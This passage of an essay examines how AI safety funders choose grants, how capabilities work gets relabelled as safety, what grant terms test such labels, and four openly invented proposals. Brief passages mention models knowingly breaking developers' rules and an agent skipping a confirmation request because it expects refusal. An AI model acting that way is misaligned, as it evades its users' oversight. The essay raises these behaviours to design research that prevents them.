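NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the program. Princeton received funding for a system that monitors home robots and self-driving cars and intervenes when necessary. The University of Virginia received funding to find rare but realistic scenarios in which driverless-car software fails, then improve the software so the failures don't recur. The Virginia project makes the software better at driving, so NSF evidently didn't reject every project that improves performance.

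Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, focused on a different kind of failure. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, mainly to address the risk that AI systems develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. One of its favorite areas was finding situations in which models break their developers' rules, but it wanted only "competent violations", in which a model effectively pursues a bad goal (Open Philanthropy, 2025). It excluded misunderstandings and mistakes because it expected them to go away as models became more capable.

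That rule would exclude a proposal about the robot that wrongly puts the chance of breakage at 5 percent, but allow one about the robot that clears a table after its owner has told it not to. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the two kinds of failure cannot be sharply separated. In another area, on how models make decisions, it excluded research into how they interpret images, which is where commonsense research now has its best case.

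These restrictions applied to particular areas, and Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside all 21, so it hadn't banned commonsense proposals. But it was relying on ordinary progress to fix commonsense mistakes. That seems reasonable for silly answers about car washes, but less so for mistakes by robots that may run on small models for years.

Coefficient Giving was more open to spillover in a later call for AI that helps people forecast events and reason soundly. It planned to give out $8 million to $10 million through this *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026. It acknowledged that the work might speed up capabilities, for instance by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It accepted the risk because the sums were modest, the projects concerned particular tasks rather than fundamental improvements to models, and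 it had tried to define the scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

These are sensible reasons, but modest funding offers little protection if a project produces an idea that everyone copies. The promise about agentic abilities is also weaker than it sounds. Coefficient Giving particularly wanted forecasts of the effects of different policies, such as emissions under a carbon tax. A world model makes the same kind of prediction, and developers can build a good predictor into an agent.

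Coefficient Giving also wanted work that AI companies might not do by default, and it listed asking clarifying questions as one way for a model to show how confident it is. A method that makes agents ask about unclear instructions would therefore have had a reasonable chance of funding, and a general world model for robots would have had a much smaller one. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would support fewer projects than planned.

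The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, selects projects mainly by the kind of harm they aim to prevent. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project must help prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, or help design systems that don't attempt them. Household accidents such as a broken glass don't threaten collective security, so most household robot proposals would fail. The same research might pass if applicants tested it on agents that control a power grid.

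The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* also requires applications to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a capable team. None of these criteria covers side effects on capabilities, so a proposal for a general world model that makes a persuasive case about power grids could get further with the Alignment Project than with NSF.

The institute's smaller Challenge Fund does have a counterfactual requirement. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* invites research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Almost any applicant can truthfully say this about their own project, so a reviewer needs to know whether somebody else would soon produce the same thing. That should be a hard test for world models, given how much companies spend on them.

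Neither Coefficient Giving's technical safety call nor the Alignment Project is open now. The technical safety call closed in April 2025. The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round for that summer (DSIT, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*), but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. Through a newer call, *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to launch ambitious safety initiatives, so that call seems a poor fit for a single dataset or test.

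### The same robot under a different title

Any rule about what counts as safety work gives applicants a reason to describe their work that way. Suppose a team expects its training method to raise the share of household jobs a robot finishes from 60 to 75 percent. The team could propose the same experiments to two funders, truthfully telling a robotics funder that the method should raise the completion rate by 15 percentage points and a safety funder that it should cut failures by 37.5 percent, from 40 to 25 percent of jobs.

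Ren and colleagues list three sources of safetywashing: grant applications, public relations, and the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research. None of these requires dishonesty, because even a sincere team knows which of its reasons for doing the work will appeal to a safety funder.

The temptation may grow as more money arrives. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi (2026) expects a lot of new philanthropic funding from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Oliver Habryka, who launched the funding platform the post describes, warns that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial.

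A funder that rejected every proposal that also improves performance would turn down some of the best accident prevention work. It would reject the Virginia project, and perhaps also the Princeton monitor, since people can give a well-monitored robot more tasks.

Whether it is worse to fund relabeled capabilities work or to reject safety work depends on how valuable the safety projects are. In an invented example, a funder receives 40 proposals that are mainly about safety and 40 relabeled capabilities projects, each asking for $1 million. A lenient reviewer funds 32 of the safety projects and 24 of the relabeled ones. A strict reviewer funds 16 and 4. If every relabeled grant wastes its $1 million and every safety project has a net benefit of *g* million dollars, the total net benefit in millions is 32*g* − 24 under the lenient reviewer and 16*g* − 4 under the strict one. The lenient reviewer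 does better whenever *g* is above 1.25, even though 43 percent of that reviewer's grants go to relabeled work.

That calculation assumes that relabeled projects do no harm beyond wasting money. If some of them speed up dangerous systems, the strict reviewer looks better. Either way, the funder would gain more from getting better at identifying relabeled projects than from adjusting how strict it is, and it can learn a lot after the grant begins.

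### Terms that test the label

The most useful grant term requires grantees to report how much general ability changed along with safety. They should start from one fixed model and include a copy trained on ordinary data, as described earlier. Open Philanthropy similarly suggested that new tests of rule-breaking should ideally also measure any loss of general capabilities.

This should be a condition of payment, because researchers and companies easily ignore advice about how to use a score. Ren and colleagues give the example of a bias test with two parts. One part mostly measures how well a model answers questions, and the test's makers intended it as a comparison for the other. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported that part as a safety result.

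Grantees should also compare their method with simply switching to a newer model. Suppose a robot handles 50 percent of hazardous scenes safely at the start of a grant and 68 percent with the new method, but by the end a newer model handles 66 percent without any special training. The grant's lasting value then depends on how much the method improves the newer model. If the newer model reaches 79 percent with the method, the method still adds 13 points, and the funder has paid for a lasting improvement. If it reaches only 67 percent, the funder has paid to get an improvement slightly early.

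Open Philanthropy required this kind of comparison, against the best simpler alternatives, from applicants whose research used a model's internal workings to monitor or change its behavior. It cited a case in which adjusting a model's internal features reduced bias no better than a well-written prompt did.

A funder also has to decide what grantees may release and who may use it. The Alignment Project decides on publication limits case by case, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Grantees own what they invent, but the project receives a worldwide license that it can pass on to others. Such a license would let a funder offer a hazard checker to every robot maker, even if the inventors lost interest. It wouldn't stop the inventors from using the checker to train a more capable robot, so the agreement would need a separate clause to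 address that.

The remaining term specifies in advance a result that would end the funding. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. One version of the Challenge Fund's terms, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, holds payment until the institute has approved a final evaluation report. Late payment gives the funder some control, but it is hard on small teams that can't pay salaries in the meantime. Milestones help only if they are about safety, because a team can deliver a trained model on schedule without preventing any accidents.

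A better milestone would be a test halfway through the project. For example, the funder could stop paying unless the robot handles at least 5 percentage points more hazardous scenes safely than the comparison copy. With 400 secret scenes and success rates around 60 to 70 percent, a useless method would pass by luck about 7 percent of the time, and a method that really adds 10 points would fail about as often. With only 100 scenes, each of these errors would happen about 23 percent of the time. (The calculation treats the two robots' results as independent.)

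If a project fails the test, the funder should still pay for the work already done, because a team that expected to repay money after a disappointing result would have a good reason to make the result look better. A partial refund is reasonable when a team can't finish its project, and the Alignment Project may ask for one in that case.

### Four invented proposals

The following proposals are illustrative, and their budgets and results are invented. The verdicts assume that the funder applies the terms above and that its safety budget covers ordinary injuries and losses as well as catastrophes.

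| Proposal (invented) | Request | What the applicants expect |
|---|---:|---|
| Commonsense training set | $3 million | Robots finish 75 percent of jobs instead of 60, and handle 64 percent of hazardous scenes safely instead of 50 |
| Household hazard test | $600,000 | 1,500 scenes that test whether robots notice hazards and act on them |
| Driverless-car simulator | $2.5 million | Predictions of which road scenes will make a car fail |
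| Asking before irreversible actions | $900,000 | Agents ask before 34 of 40 harmful actions instead of 10 |

### The training set: send to an ordinary research budget

The applicants want $2.4 million to collect two million short videos of household events, with written explanations of what caused each event and what might happen next. They would spend another $500,000 training a robot on the videos and $100,000 testing how it handles hazards. This is general commonsense training for the acting agent, with about 3 percent of the budget going to hazard testing.

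The applicants cite 50 robot accidents, but reviewers find that missing facts caused only 8 of them. If the training prevented half of those, it would prevent 4 accidents, or 8 percent of the total. The applicants also claim the robot will be better aligned. In their pilot study it recognized more of its owner's unstated wishes, but it still respected only 60 percent of those it recognized, so they have no evidence for this claim.

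Most of the expected safety gain would come from general improvement. If hazard handling usually rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of jobs finished, as in the earlier example, the 15-point rise in jobs finished accounts for 12 of the 14 points gained in hazard handling. Suppose the robots' unsafe responses cause 200 injuries a year. The other 2 points would cut unsafe responses from 50 percent of hazardous scenes to 48 percent, preventing about 8 injuries a year. If newer models would handle hazards equally well after a year, the project would cost $375,000 per injury prevented.

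In this example they do catch up, because a model released during the project handles 66 percent of the scenes safely without the training set. The training set would probably speed up capabilities only slightly, since companies already collect a lot of similar video. But if the applicants released it openly, every robot maker could add it to its next training run. Keeping it private wouldn't help much either, because the applicants themselves want to build a more capable robot.

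The training set may be excellent research, and a robotics funder might gladly pay for it. A comparison with ordinary video could reverse the decision. Suppose a copy of the robot trained on the same amount of household video, without the explanations, also finished 75 percent of jobs but handled only 52 percent of hazards safely. The explanations would then have raised the share of hazards handled safely by 12 percentage points without improving general ability. If that gain carried over to newer models, a safety funder could reasonably pay for the explanations.

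### The hazard test: fund with conditions

This proposal would pay for 1,000 hazardous scenes and 500 harmless ones that look similar. Testers would ask robots what could go wrong in each scene, then give them a task there. In some tasks, the warning would come at the beginning and the danger near the end. The applicants would spend $350,000 on the scenes, $150,000 on trials with robots, and $100,000 on an outside group to keep most of the scenes secret and score new robots for two years.

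A test doesn't prevent accidents unless somebody acts on the scores. Here a large retailer has agreed in writing not to sell robots that score below a certain level. Robot makers probably have their own tests already, but they have less reason to publish bad results, so the grant would give customers test results they couldn't otherwise get.

In a pilot with 20 models, the ability to name hazards had a correlation of 0.78 with general capabilities. The correlation was only 0.25 for acting safely on a hazard that the model had named. Naming scores will probably rise as models improve, so the applicants should report the two results separately instead of averaging them.

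Averaging the two scores could also rank first the robot that safely handles fewer hazards. Suppose robot A names 96 percent of hazards and acts safely on half of those, while robot B names 70 percent and acts safely on 74 percent of those. Robot A has the higher average, 73 against 72, but it names and safely handles 48 percent of all the hazards, compared with 52 percent for robot B.

The test would do little to speed up capable agents, although developers could train on any scenes that leak. The funder should therefore pay the $600,000 on condition that the outside group holds at least 1,000 of the scenes and that nobody sells a practice version to robot makers.

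A funder concerned only with catastrophes would probably say no. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a separate call on improving capability evaluations, required new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risk, and a test about pan handles wouldn't qualify. A funder with a broader remit would also say no if the retailer withdrew and no insurer, regulator or other buyer wanted the scores, because the test would then mostly give developers something to train for.

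### The simulator: fund only the measurement, with conditions

A university and a driverless-car company ask for $2 million to build a simulator and $500,000 to compare its predictions with real drives on a test track. They argue that driverless cars still misread unusual scenes, and the incidents in closed freeway lanes support that claim.

The applicants do not claim that their work would help with alignment. Their simulator would be separate from the car's driving software, but the company could also use it for training and would probably build one without the $2 million.

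As with other simulators, safety money is better spent on measuring the errors, and the $500,000 would pay for that. Suppose the researchers stage 300 scenes on the track and the real car fails in 60. The simulator predicts 42 of those failures and misses 18. It also wrongly predicts a failure in 30 of the 240 scenes the car handles well. Its predicted failure rate is therefore 24 percent (72 out of 300), when the true rate is 20 percent.

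Now suppose the simulator reports an 18 percent failure rate for a rival's car in the same scenes. That looks only a quarter lower. But if *r* is the reported rate and the simulator makes the same kinds of errors for both cars, the true rate is

(*r* − 0.125) / (0.70 − 0.125)

because the simulator catches 70 percent of real failures and raises a false alarm in 12.5 percent of the other scenes. For the rival, this gives about 10 percent, so its car really fails about half as often. A regulator who knew only the simulator's reported rates would badly underestimate the difference.

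The funder should pay the $500,000 if the applicants agree to publish both error rates, whatever they turn out to be. An outside group should hold the staged scenes, and the company shouldn't train on them until the results are public. NSF's Virginia award also covered improvements to the driving software, but a company that sells rides can pay for those itself.

If the company insisted on approving the results before publication, the funder should withdraw the $500,000 as well. The funder should instead provide the other $2 million if regulators and independent testers couldn't get access to any adequate simulator, and if they, rather than the company, would control the one built with the money.

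### Asking before irreversible actions: fund

The last team wants to train agents to ask before doing something they can't undo, such as deleting a company's backups or throwing away a box of old letters. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, 40 involve an irreversible action that the user would forbid. The current agent asks in 10 of those cases and goes ahead in the other 30. The team expects the trained agent to ask in 34, leaving 6 mishaps if users answer correctly.

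The agent's main problem is failing to act on what it knows. When researchers describe the 40 actions to a fresh copy of the agent, it correctly answers in 38 cases that the action is irreversible and that the user would want to be asked. To count as alignment work, the project needs evidence that it would change what the agent does with knowledge it already has, and this test provides it.

The method would also have little effect on general ability. The share of tasks the agent finishes is expected to fall from 70 to 69 percent. A newer model asks in 14 of the 40 cases without the method and in 35 with it, so the method would still help after an upgrade.

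An alternative is to always require confirmation for a fixed list of actions, such as deleting files or making payments. In this example, the list catches 28 of the 40 harmful actions but also interrupts 300 of the 960 harmless tasks, compared with 50 for the trained agent. People who have to approve 300 harmless actions may well start clicking "yes" without reading.

But a fixed list works even when the agent has a reason not to ask, such as expecting the answer to be no. The trial should therefore include tasks in which asking is likely to stop the agent from reaching its goal. Users should keep the list for the most dangerous actions, whatever the trial shows.

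People might also use the agent more if they trusted it more, but with mishaps falling from 30 to 6 per 1,000 tasks, use would have to grow fivefold before total mishaps returned to their old level. The method doesn't help the agent plan further ahead or learn new jobs, so it should do little to speed up the development of more capable systems. Companies have some reason to develop it themselves, but they also want to sell agents that don't interrupt users.

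The funder should pay the $900,000 on the standard terms, but stop funding the project halfway through if the agent asks first for fewer than 60 percent of 200 new harmful actions. The funder should decline the proposal if a better list, combined with tighter permissions, prevented as many mishaps with as few interruptions, because companies could install that list without waiting for a research project.
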